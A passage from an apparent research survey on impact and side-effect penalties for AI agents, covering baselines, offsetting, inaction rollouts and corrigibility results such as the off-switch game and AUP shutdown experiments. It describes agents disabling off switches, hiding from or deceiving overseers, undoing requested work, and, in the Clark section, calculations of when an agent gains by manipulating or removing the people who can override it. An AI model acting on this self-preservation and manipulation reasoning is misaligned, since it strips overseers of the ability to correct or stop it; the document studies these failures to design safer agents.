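Now suppose the agent can see that the person is about to knock over the vase. If it does nothing, the vase breaks and the penalty is $0.9 - 0 = 0.9$. If it blocks the person, the vase is worth 1, which is above the baseline, so there is no penalty. The agent is therefore penalized for doing nothing even though that is the default, which could not happen in a deterministic world.

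The table compares this with a baseline that follows what the person was going to do on this particular occasion.

| What the agent does | Averaged baseline, person about to break vase | Averaged baseline, person leaves vase alone | Same-occasion baseline, person about to break vase | Same-occasion baseline, person leaves vase alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks the person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
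| Breaks the vase | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

With the same-occasion baseline, the agent no longer benefits from blocking the person, but it isn't penalized for it either, so a slight advantage for its task could still lead it to block them. If the penalty counted gains as well as losses, it would be 1 for blocking. With the averaged baseline, this penalty is only 0.1 for blocking, still much lower than the 0.9 for doing nothing.

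The averaged baseline gives the largest penalties for unusual choices. If the person breaks the vase with probability $p$, the penalty for letting them is $1 - p$. Suppose the same formula applies to a woman who eats her cake on 99% of evenings and gives it away on the other 1%. The agent's penalty is 0.01 for letting her eat it and 0.99 for letting her give it away. The agent therefore has little reason to interfere with her habits but a strong reason to interfere when she does something unusual.

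Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty handles this example differently because it compares probabilities. Suppose the agent computes it before the person arrives, and the condition of the vase is the only variable. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks with probability 0.1 in both worlds and the penalty is zero. A policy of blocking the person lowers the probability to 0, so the penalty is 0.1. But an agent could block the person every time and break the vase itself on one visit in ten. The probability would still be 0.1 and the penalty zero, although the agent would now decide when the vase breaks.

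### Replaying the same occasion

In a simulator, a designer can get a same-occasion baseline by fixing the *random seed*, the number from which the simulator generates its chance events. Krakovna and colleagues would revise their definition so that an interference incentive exists if the baseline policy isn't optimal for a given seed. Fixing the seed makes the environment deterministic, so the theorem applies again. Outside a simulator, people's behavior has no seed to fix, and nobody can rerun an evening without the robot to see what its owner would have done.

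An alternative is to estimate what would have happened from what did happen. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, treat each outcome as the result of the state, the action and a hidden chance factor. They use the observed outcome to infer what the chance factor could have been, then work out the outcome under a different action. But many causal models can fit the same data and give different answers.

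Suppose a vase breaks on 10% of evenings, whether the robot mops or stands idle. Tonight the robot mopped and the vase broke. The probability that it would have broken if the robot had stood idle could be anything from 0 to 1, because two different explanations fit the data. A clumsy visitor may break the vase on the same evenings whatever the robot does. Or the robot may keep the visitor out when it mops and break the vase itself, equally often but on different evenings.

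Lally and colleagues report that such loose or useless bounds are common without extra assumptions, and get worse over a sequence of steps. One standard assumption, *counterfactual stability*, is that changing the action changes the outcome only if it makes some other outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. Having the robot do nothing would not make an intact vase more likely, so this unchecked assumption implies that the vase would certainly have broken anyway and that the robot is not to blame.

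Better data only partly solves the problem. In one of Lally and colleagues' grid worlds, the true value of a policy was 333. With a model learned from 10,000 simulated paths, the average bounds on that value were 183 and 398. With the exact transition probabilities, they were still 249 and 387. Committing to a single causal model is also risky. In the Frozen Lake test, policies based on one popular model had an average worst-case value of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for policies designed to work under every model that fit the data.

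### Effects that pass through other people

Even a perfect replay leaves a problem, because people react to what the agent does. Suppose the robot mops the floor and its owner, pleased with the clean kitchen, invites friends over to eat the cake. If the robot had done nothing, the floor would have stayed dirty and she wouldn't have invited them. The eaten cake is a deviation from the inaction baseline, so the robot has a reason to hide the cake before the guests arrive. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to an agent with no task, and this robot has already departed from the default to do its job.

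*Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* calls such an agent clingy and proposes penalizing it only for the effects of its own actions, not for what people do in response. But then an agent could avoid penalties by getting people to do damage for it. The post finds no way to distinguish threatening someone into breaking a vase from doing something after which they decide to break it, without a value judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

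In a comment on the post, Krakovna doubts that penalizing people's reactions would necessarily lead an agent to immobilize them, since that would itself be a large effect. She suggests the penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence. This seems right when restraining people would move the world further from the baseline, but in the cake example, preventing the party moves it closer.

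Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, define a measure of how much of an action's effect passes through other agents and test it in simulations, including one of sepsis treatment. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides the total effect between the agents' behavior and the environment's dynamics. With such a breakdown, a designer could leave the owner's party out of the robot's penalty. However, these methods also depend on causal assumptions. They measure how much influence passed through a person, but a designer would still have to judge whether the agent had informed, tricked or threatened that person.

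A designer could also compare how well off people are. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this with its *counterfactual harm gap*, the expected improvement if the AI had made a default decision instead of the one it is considering. If the owner and her friends enjoy the party, the eaten cake no longer counts against the robot. The designer still needs a default decision and a causal model, and must also know what is good for the people involved.

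One agent's effects are easier to separate in software, where people can often rerun events. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, language-model agents worked on shared code, and some received feedback identifying exactly which code had broken the tests. The results suggest that feedback about the effects of earlier actions can help agents keep granting favors while choosing safer ways to do so. However, removing an edit and rerunning the tests doesn't show what a colleague would have done if she had never seen the edit.

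## Penalties that undo or discourage the benefit people asked for

An inaction baseline also conflicts with the task. People usually ask an agent for something that wouldn't happen if it did nothing, so the result they want is a deviation from the baseline. The agent can collect its reward for the task and then lower its penalty by undoing the work, which researchers call *offsetting*.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

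Krakovna and colleagues built a test for offsetting in their 2018 paper. A conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, moving doesn't reduce its reward, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then leave it alone.

With an inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for keeping the rescued vase intact. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and an intact vase counts as a deviation of 0.1 from a broken one. The agent takes the vase off the belt and receives a reward of 50. In the baseline world the vase stays on the belt and soon breaks, and from then on the agent incurs a penalty of $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ at every step. If 12 steps remain, the agent's total is $50 - 12 = 38$ if it keeps the vase safe. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks two steps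 later than in the baseline world, the total is $50 - 2 = 48$, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back to break.

Changing $\beta$ doesn't fix this. A lower value shrinks the gain from putting the vase back, but the agent loses nothing by moving, so any gain is enough to make it put the vase back. Above $\beta = 250$, the penalty for even a brief rescue exceeds the reward, and the agent never takes the vase off the belt.

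Relative reachability penalizes only losses, but discounting makes it penalize the agent for an intact vase. In the baseline world the vase is already broken. An agent with an intact vase needs a few steps to get to a world with a broken one, and those steps lower that world's reachability. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and three steps, it is about 0.97 instead of 1. Without discounting, it stays at 1 for as long as the agent can still break the vase, so there is no penalty for the agent to remove by breaking it. A measure that also penalizes gains penalizes the intact vase with or without discounting, because the agent can do things with it that are impossible in the baseline world.

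The table shows what the agents did with the vase after rescuing it.

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Left it safe | Put it back | Left it safe |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Left it safe | Left it safe | Left it safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Left it safe | Put it back | Left it safe |
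| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Left it safe | Left it safe | Left it safe |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | Left it safe | Put it back | Left it safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Left it safe | Sometimes put it back | Left it safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, gains and losses | Left it safe | Put it back | Left it safe |

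Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to training that probably hadn't converged. The starting-state baseline passes this test because the vase was intact when the agent began, but it also made agents take the diner's sushi.

An undiscounted relative reachability penalty that counts only losses passed both the sushi and vase tests with an ordinary inaction baseline. But it passed the vase test only because the agent could still break the vase later. If the owner who asked the agent to save the vase came to carry it home, the agent would lose that ability and the penalty would rise. The agent would therefore have a reason to stop her from taking it.

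Turner and colleagues included a similar test, called Offset, and compared the failure it checks for to a factory robot building a car and immediately taking it apart. The agent earned 1 point for rescuing the vase and lost 2 on a hidden score if it put the vase back. Of their seven agents, only the two with an ordinary inaction baseline put it back. One used relative reachability, and the other was a version of AUP that differed from the full version only in its baseline. The full version left the vase safe, so the baseline was responsible.

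### Comparing one action at a time

To remove this incentive, Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which leaves out only the agent's latest action. Krakovna and colleagues write it as

$$s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)},$$

the state at time $t$ if the agent stops acting after time $t-1$.

When the agent takes the vase off the belt, the baseline is a vase that is still on the belt, so the agent is penalized once, in the same step as it receives its reward of 50. One step later, the vase will stay safe if the agent does nothing. Doing nothing then carries a penalty of zero, the lowest possible, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to put the vase back.

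In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed damage. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the penalty compares an intact vase on the belt with an intact vase beside it, and these states are almost the same. By the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is already part of the baseline. An agent could break any number of vases this way with almost no penalty.

Designers deal with this by adding *inaction rollouts*. The agent uses a model of the world to project both states forward, assuming that it does nothing more, and compares the two projections. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value $V$ in the deviation measure with a weighted average over the projection:

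$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V(s^{(k)}),$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing. For example, let an intact vase be worth 1 and a broken one 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent puts the vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the projection is worth $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$. If the agent leaves the vase where it was, the projection is worth 1. The loss of 0.81 now counts against the agent as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

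Turner and colleagues compare the projections at a single later step, which is easier to compute but misses any damage after that step. Lindner and colleagues object that these projections assume the agent does nothing more. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing in such a projection, so a safe jump may look like a fall. They suggest projecting the agent's actual policy instead.

### The open door

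Rollouts penalize an agent for starting something harmful but give it no reason to stop the harm afterward. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in their 2020 paper with an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house.

With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing. This penalty stands even if the agent later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing it takes an extra step, so the agent leaves it open. If the measure penalizes gains as well as losses, closing the door would add a second penalty, because an intact vase is now a deviation from the default.

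With the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent closes the door. The penalty compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, so a broken vase would keep adding to the penalty.

The harm can be worse than a broken vase. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's forum name) describes a car that has accelerated toward its destination. The car will keep its speed by default, so a penalty with a stepwise baseline gives it no reason to brake for a pedestrian at a red light. The forum post *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes an agent that has nearly finished building a nuclear power plant. The plant will soon start running, and it will leak radiation unless the agent adds the safety features. The leak is already the default, so preventing it counts as a deviation.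 More generally, according to the post, such an agent wouldn't prevent harm from its own actions if it learned of the harm only after acting. Rollouts can't help, because they include only what the agent foresaw when it acted.

Because of the door example, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the ordinary inaction baseline in 2020, although they had earlier proposed a version of the stepwise one. They argue that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. The agent should close the door, which it opened only to get to the store, but it should not undo its rescue of the vase from the belt, because that was the purpose of the task. The ordinary baseline gives the agent an incentive to undo both effects, and the stepwise baseline removes both incentives.

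Their solution is to let the agent offset and to use the task reward to protect the result. The designer rewards the agent at every step while the vase is intact, rather than only once for taking it off the belt. In the example above, the penalty for an intact vase was 1 per step, so a reward of more than 1 per step is enough to make the agent leave it alone. The designer only has to specify the task, which is easier than listing everything the agent shouldn't do.

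Lindner and colleagues give three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough that the agent accepts serious side effects to get it. Many tasks have no clear end. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished also has a new reason to avoid being switched off, which the next section covers. They add that a designer can't assign a reward to every consequence of a task, even though those consequences are often why someone wanted it done. In 2021 they considered offsetting unsolved and called for a new baseline.

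Vika's post also led to a discussion of another option for tasks with infrequent rewards, which is to restart the inaction baseline from the state where the agent last received a reward. This handles both examples. After the rescue, the baseline contains a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. On the way to the store, the baseline still begins in the house with the door closed, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But if the agent reaches the store before the wind knocks over the vase, the baseline restarts with the door open, and the agent isn't penalized for the breakage.

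### Curing the patient and keeping the death rate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the talk *AI Alignment*, applies the same reasoning to medicine. His slides consider a penalty that compares the world after an action $a$ with the world after doing nothing, by adding up how far everything has moved:

$$\sum_i \left\| x_i^a - x_i^\varnothing \right\|.$$

One problem he lists is the instruction this penalty would amount to: "If cancer cured, make sure the patient still dies."

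A simplified example describes the world a year from now by only whether the patient's tumor is gone and whether she is alive. If the agent does nothing, the tumor remains and she dies. If the agent cures her and she lives, the world differs from this baseline in two ways. If the agent cures her and she dies of something else, it differs in only one. An agent rewarded for removing the tumor gets the same reward whether she lives or dies, but a smaller penalty if she dies.

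*Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI that is told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI then takes steps to keep the Earth's annual death statistics constant. These statistics stay the same whoever dies, so the AI could offset the lives it saves by killing people other than the patients it cured.

Nobody has built an agent that could do this, and the example assumes that its designers reward the cure but not the patients' survival. Rewarding survival would give the agent a reason to keep the patients alive, but their survival would have other effects. Arbital mentions that hospitals would lose income, the population would grow, and people would notice that their cancer was gone. These are all deviations from a world without a cure, and designers are unlikely to have rewarded each one.

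The agent can also reduce its penalty by keeping people from noticing what it has done. In an Arbital example, an AI told to paint all cars pink obscures people's vision so that they can't see the new color. In *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, the car's owner sees the new color and posts about it online, which changes many computers and minds in ways that are hard to reverse. The agent can prevent this by tricking the owner into thinking the car is still its old color. According to the post, an agent will fail this test if it tries to keep the world as similar as possible to its starting state, or to a world in which the agent was never active.

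### Does the stepwise baseline allow for people's reactions?

Turner and colleagues write that the stepwise baseline "aims to allow for the response of other agents", including humans. The idea is that people keep responding to what the agent does, and each new baseline includes the changes they have made.

This works for reactions that have already begun. Once the patient has recovered, the default includes her being alive and planning to tell her friends and go back to work. The agent is not penalized for leaving her alone and can't reduce its penalty by silencing or harming her.

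It doesn't work when the agent is choosing how to treat her, because the rollouts include her predicted reaction. Suppose the agent can give her the medicine openly or hide it in her food so that she thinks she recovered on her own. The cure counts as a deviation of 0.2 either way. If she knows about the medicine, she will tell other patients, who will ask for it too, adding 0.4. With $\beta = 10$ and a reward of 50, the open treatment is worth $50 - 6 = 44$ and the secret one $50 - 2 = 48$. The agent would give up to 4 units of reward to keep the treatment secret. A commenter on the test-case post makes the general point that a stepwise agent would still choose plans that people react to less.

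The size of this incentive depends on how far ahead the rollouts extend. In Krakovna and colleagues' formula, a permanent change that begins $k$ steps later is weighted by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reaction 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A designer could shorten the rollouts to leave out most human reactions, but that would also leave out the slow damage that rollouts are meant to detect.

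The deviation measure also determines which effects are penalized. A penalty on every change in the world counts every conversation the patient has, while AUP and relative reachability count her reactions only if they affect what the agent can do. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner says that AUP would never register a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, and the same would apply to a distant conversation. But when a nursing robot's patient recovers and goes home, the robot can no longer do anything that involves her. These measures penalize the robot for her departure, so it has a reason to prefer treatments that keep her in the ward.

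The two vase tests show that the stepwise baseline stops an agent from undoing its own work. They don't show whether it lets people make use of the result, because neither test includes a person who could react to the rescued vase, for example by taking it home or putting flowers in it.

A simple repair would be to exempt everything that follows from completing the task. Arbital objects that this allows too much, because the agent could paint the cars with self-replicating nanomachines, and their spread would be exempt too. The article then considers exempting only typical consequences. Most ways of painting a car lead to people seeing the new color, and few lead to runaway nanomachines. But someone who asks an AI to shut down a nuclear plant wants as little radiation as possible, not the typical amount for a shutdown.

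A designer might also want a penalty to count some reactions that look harmless. The test-case post describes a variant, suggested by Armstrong, of an example by him and Levinstein in which an agent makes breakfast for a swing voter. The agent can make an ordinary breakfast or a "mega-breakfast" that only this AI can make, which is tastier and more nutritious than any other. The voter will choose one candidate after the ordinary breakfast and the other after the better one. Side-effect penalties typically lead to the ordinary breakfast, so the voter gets a worse meal than the agent could have made because of how a better one would have affected the vote. The post tentatively agrees with that result, and worries about the related case because an AI that may tip many close decisions could have a large influence on the world.

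## Correction and shutdown as penalized changes

Sometimes a person changes the agent itself. A woman sees her painting robot using the wrong color and goes to switch it off. The penalty formulas count the shutdown as a large change, because a robot that is off can't reach any other state or pursue any goal.

Even without a side-effect penalty, the robot has a reason to stay on, because it gets no reward for painting once she switches it off. A penalty can counteract this reason, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, depending on the baseline and on whether the penalty counts gains.

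### Gains, losses and useful work

Suppose the woman will switch the robot off unless it hides. The robot's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals falls to 0 if it does nothing and stays at 10 if it hides. A penalty on losses alone does not penalize hiding, since $\max(0-10,\,0) = 0$. A penalty on every change, as in AUP, gives hiding a penalty of $|0-10| = 10$.

Penalizing gains also discourages useful work. Suppose a robot's abilities would total 10 if it did nothing and 14 if it repaired a broken elevator. At AUP's default weight of 0.67, the penalty for the repair is $0.67 \times 4/10$, or about 0.27. If the reward for the repair is 0.2, the robot leaves the elevator broken, whereas it would fix it if only losses were penalized. A lower weight would make the repair worthwhile, but it would also reduce the penalty for hiding, because the formula measures how much more the robot can do,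 not how it gained those abilities.

### What a one-step comparison misses

Even the absolute version can fail if it looks only one step ahead. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, and it shuts down if it doesn't. Its only auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step that it is on. With $\gamma = 0.996$, the two options are worth

$$Q(\text{disable}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 250, \qquad Q(\varnothing) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 249.$$

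Doing nothing is worth almost as much as disabling the switch because $Q$ assumes that the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can. At the second step, it still has time to disable the switch, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. If the agent kept doing nothing, it would shut down and receive no more reward. Inaction rollouts allow a comparison with that outcome, which gives a penalty of 250.

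AUP then divides by the scale, here 249, and multiplies by the weight. At the default weight, the penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.003 with the one-step comparison and about 0.67 with the rollouts. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 but ends the episode, which carries a penalty of 0.67, so the agent gains 0.33 overall. The agent will therefore disable the switch to reach the goal when the penalty for doing so is 0.003, but not when it is 0.67, because that exceeds the gain.

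With these simplified numbers, the protection disappears when the weight falls below about 0.5, because the agent can then incur both penalties and still gain overall. If the agent can finish its task only by disabling the switch, a designer who lowers the weight until the agent does something useful will reach a weight at which the agent resists shutdown.

### Two sets of off-switch experiments

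Turner and colleagues tested whether agents would disable an off-switch in a grid world called Correction. The episode ends after two steps, before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and not finish the task. Only two of the seven agents did this.

| Agent | Baseline | Changes penalized | Off switch |
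|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Left alone |
| Inaction AUP | Inaction | Gains and losses | Left alone |
| Decrease AUP | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Disabled |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Disabled |
| Starting-state AUP | Starting state | Gains and losses | Disabled |
| Model-free AUP | One-step comparison | Gains and losses | Disabled |
| Standard | None | None | Disabled |

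The losses-only agents failed because they lost nothing by staying on. Turner and colleagues attribute the failures of the model-free and starting-state agents to delayed effects. At the start, the agent still has time to disable the switch, so the starting-state baseline already includes a long working life. Disabling the switch keeps the agent close to that baseline, whereas shutdown would move it far away.

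Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in an off-switch world that Turner and colleagues had designed, and got a different result for the starting-state baseline. With that baseline, the agent left the switch alone under all eight deviation measures they tried. With an inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the three losses-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, and left it alone under the other five measures. They had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic world, and the off-switch world is not deterministic.

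Krakovna and colleagues think their starting-state agents passed "probably because this is an irreversible action". An agent that has destroyed its off switch can't return to a world with a working one. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because disabling the switch was permanent in the other study too, and one of the measures that passed was a form of attainable utility. A better explanation is that the two groups chose penalty weights differently. Krakovna and colleagues picked the weight that scored best on the hidden measure, whereas Turner and colleagues compared their AUP agents at a fixed weight of 0.67. Turner and colleagues also report that the starting-state agent left the switch alone when $\lambda$ was above 1. Above that weight, reaching the goal is no longer worth the penalty, so the agent has no use for extra time. Neither group ran the other's settings, so this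 explanation is a guess.

The starting-state agents' success gives little reassurance. A robot that hides from its owner can come out again later, so a measure that counts only irreversible changes wouldn't penalize hiding. Results also depend on how the designer models shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that their inaction-baseline results don't carry over to another test world, where the interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

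In Correction, the shutdown happens at a set time whatever the agent does, but the woman with the painting robot comes to switch it off because of what it did. If the robot had never acted, she would have left it on, so an inaction baseline penalizes the shutdown as a deviation. The robot can avoid that penalty by painting the right color, or by painting the wrong color where she won't look. A stepwise baseline removes the incentive to hide once she is on her way, but the robot still has an incentive to choose an out-of-sight spot beforehand, because the rollouts include her reaction.

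### Paying the agent to accept correction

A designer could directly penalize an agent for refusing to shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) shows how this goes wrong in a grid world where the agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. With no penalty, the agent crosses the tile and refuses any request. If refusing carries a penalty, it first detours to press a button that blocks requests. If accepting earns a reward, it goes back over the tile to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made.

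Hudson's repair lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, then rewards it as if it had refused even when it accepts. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 with refusal and 5 with acceptance, and the route past the button is worth 9. Under the new reward, the direct route gives 10 even if the agent accepts a shutdown on the way, plus a small bonus for accepting. The button route gives 9 plus the bonus, so the agent goes straight to the target and accepts requests. The agent also ignores all later rewards, which removes its reason to protect its present goal. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance, but if the agent could block requests without losing any reward, blocking them would be just as attractive as not blocking them.

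Researchers disagree about whether an agent should ever bring about its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual ban on causing shutdown requests, because perhaps an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses making shutdown the AI's primary goal, so that a system capable enough to defeat its safeguards would use that ability to turn itself off. One risk is that the system would first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it stays off.

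### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a different reason to accept shutdown. Its robot tries to maximize what a human values but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows the action's value to her, $U$, and shutdown is worth 0. If she is rational, she allows the action only when $U$ isn't negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$.

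Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth $10$ with probability $0.6$ and $-10$ with probability $0.4$. Acting at once is worth $6 - 4 = 2$. Waiting is worth $6$, because the human will stop the robot if the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

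The proof requires the robot to treat her decision as information. If the robot instead models her as part of the environment, with a fixed 50% chance of switching it off, waiting is worth only half of 2, and the robot does better by acting at once.

The robot has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. If she decides correctly with probability $q$, waiting is worth $10q - 4$ in the example, which is better than acting at once only if $q$ is above 0.6. More generally, when a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, a robot that leans toward acting will wait only if her accuracy exceeds its confidence that the action is good. A robot that is 99% confident would defer only to someone who is right more than 99% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human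 error. The robot acts at once when the benefit it expects her to block by mistake exceeds the harm it expects her to prevent.

For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the advantage of waiting as

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is how fast the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty is a reason for the robot to wait only to the extent that her decisions track the action's value. The researchers accept that waiting is sometimes wrong. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

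Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, excess uncertainty made the robot less valuable to the human, and the loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. They also note that if the robot can learn about $U$ in other ways, it may disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that errors in the set of reward functions a robot considers possible can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues that it would be safer to rely on one small verified module than on all the robot's beliefs about values being correct.

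Even a well-designed robot may not always defer to a rational human if the two know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. The assistant knows which version of the operating system the code fits, but only the user knows which version is running. If the assistant always asks, the user's best rule is to allow the code on the new version and stop it on the old one, since she can't see what the assistant saw. For some observations, the assistant can do better by not deferring. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a value-learning agent will respect shutdown under four conditions, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the human has observed.

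Adding a side-effect penalty can also reverse the result, because the robot is unsure about $U$ but not about the penalty. In the example with a rational human, waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once, and the human switches the robot off with probability 0.4. If the penalty is more than 10 for shutdown and zero for the action, the expected penalty for waiting exceeds 4, so the robot acts without asking.

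### Ranking deference above low impact

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids this conflict by ranking the agent's objectives. A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can satisfy five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment where the agent can shut down, rewrite its own reward, or reach catastrophic states that its reward wrongly counts as good. The proposed agent therefore has five separate objectives, in this order:

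1. *Deference*: it gains 1 for waiting for approval and loses 1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: it loses reward for changing the probability that the off switch will work.
3. *Truthfulness*: it gains 1 if everything it tells the human is true and loses 1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: it incurs an AUP penalty, computed from its beliefs about the state of the world.
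5. *Task reward*: it earns an ordinary reward between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent adds these up with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$, spaced far enough apart that lower objectives can't outweigh higher ones. Suppose $B = 1$ and the weights are 14, 7, 6, 5 and 1. An agent that acts without approval loses 28 on deference. The most it could gain from the other four objectives is $7 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 26$, so acting without approval always lowers its total score. Even if the low-impact term counts shutdown as a change, that term can contribute only 5.

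The ranking also makes the agent wait for approval however unreliable the human is, so it would wait for the toddler too. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, since an agent can obey someone who approves harmful actions. The benefit guarantee requires that the human stop the agent whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown not be harmful in itself.

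Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that learn the objectives imperfectly and act over many steps, but under a severe condition. The proof assumes that the margin by which each safety objective prevails is greater than

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5).$$

The low-impact margin can't exceed $\alpha_4$, and the sum in parentheses is more than $4\alpha_4$, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below $1/9$. A reward two steps away is then worth at most about 1% of its immediate value. So the multi-step theorem doesn't cover an agent that plans far ahead, such as the one in the AUP experiments, which had a $\gamma$ of 0.996. Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one modified by an attacker, will ever violate corrigibility, although it is feasible to check a limited number of steps.

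### Override as a cost for almost any goal

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the possibility of human override lowers the expected success of almost any goal that takes time to achieve. If people intervene with probability $v$ and an intervention costs the agent $L$ on average, the expected cost is

$$d = vL.$$

For a goal worth 100, with $v = 0.05$ and $L = 80$, the agent expects to lose 4. The calculation doesn't depend on what the goal is, but it assumes that the agent regards the goal as settled and expects no benefit from correction, either in learning about the goal or in catching its own mistakes.

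This cost gives the agent a reason to reduce the chance of an override, but doing so may not be worthwhile. Clark compares compliance with making oneself indispensable, influencing the people in charge and removing them. The gain over compliance from response $i$ is

$$R_i = q_i\Delta_i - c_i - p_i(d'_i - d),$$

where $q_i$ is its chance of success, $\Delta_i$ the part of $d$ it would recover, $c_i$ its cost, $p_i$ the chance that it provokes an intervention and $d'_i$ the loss if it does. Suppose an attempt to influence the operators costs 0.3 and has a 50% chance of recovering 2, and a provoked intervention would cost 90. The attempt then pays only if the chance of provoking one is below about 0.8%. Removing people altogether would also cost the agent the electricity, hardware and maintenance they supply.

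A goal of promoting human welfare rules out killing everyone, but Clark argues that it may not stop the agent from manipulating the few people who can override it. Clark estimates that about 20,000 people, or 2.5 in every million, work at frontier laboratories and their regulators. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare and counts manipulation as a harm only to those manipulated, that harm barely affects the total. The argument fails if the goal forbids manipulating anyone, or if it counts the loss of control over the AI as a harm to the whole population.

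Clark accepts that an agent with well-founded uncertainty about its goal can have an incentive to allow overrides, as in the off-switch game. Clark also accepts that nobody knows how common settled goals are in trained systems. When Clark gave eight frontier models only the premises, six derived the incentive to reduce overrides in most of their attempts. This shows that they can follow the argument, but it doesn't show whether they would act on it.

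A side-effect penalty can change this loss. Suppose shutdown carries a penalty of 20 under a starting-state baseline. Then $L$ rises from 80 to 100 and $d$ from 4 to 5, so the agent has more to gain from keeping people away from the switch. If the baseline already includes the shutdown and the penalty counts gains, the agent is instead penalized for staying on.

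## Penalties on variance and surprise

All the penalties so far compare the world with a baseline, and each baseline causes problems in some cases. A designer could avoid baselines by penalizing the agent whenever its surroundings vary or surprise it. Such a *variance penalty* might suit an agent that has to keep something steady, such as the temperature of a building. But it also penalizes the agent for changes that people would have made anyway, which an inaction baseline would cancel out.

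### Varying states, varying rewards and surprise

Take an office where a controller runs the heating and people can change the setting. The variance of the temperature is its average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the controller's own errors produce a variance of 1 and people changing the setting produce a variance of 4. If the two are independent, they add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(T) = 1 + 4 = 5.$$

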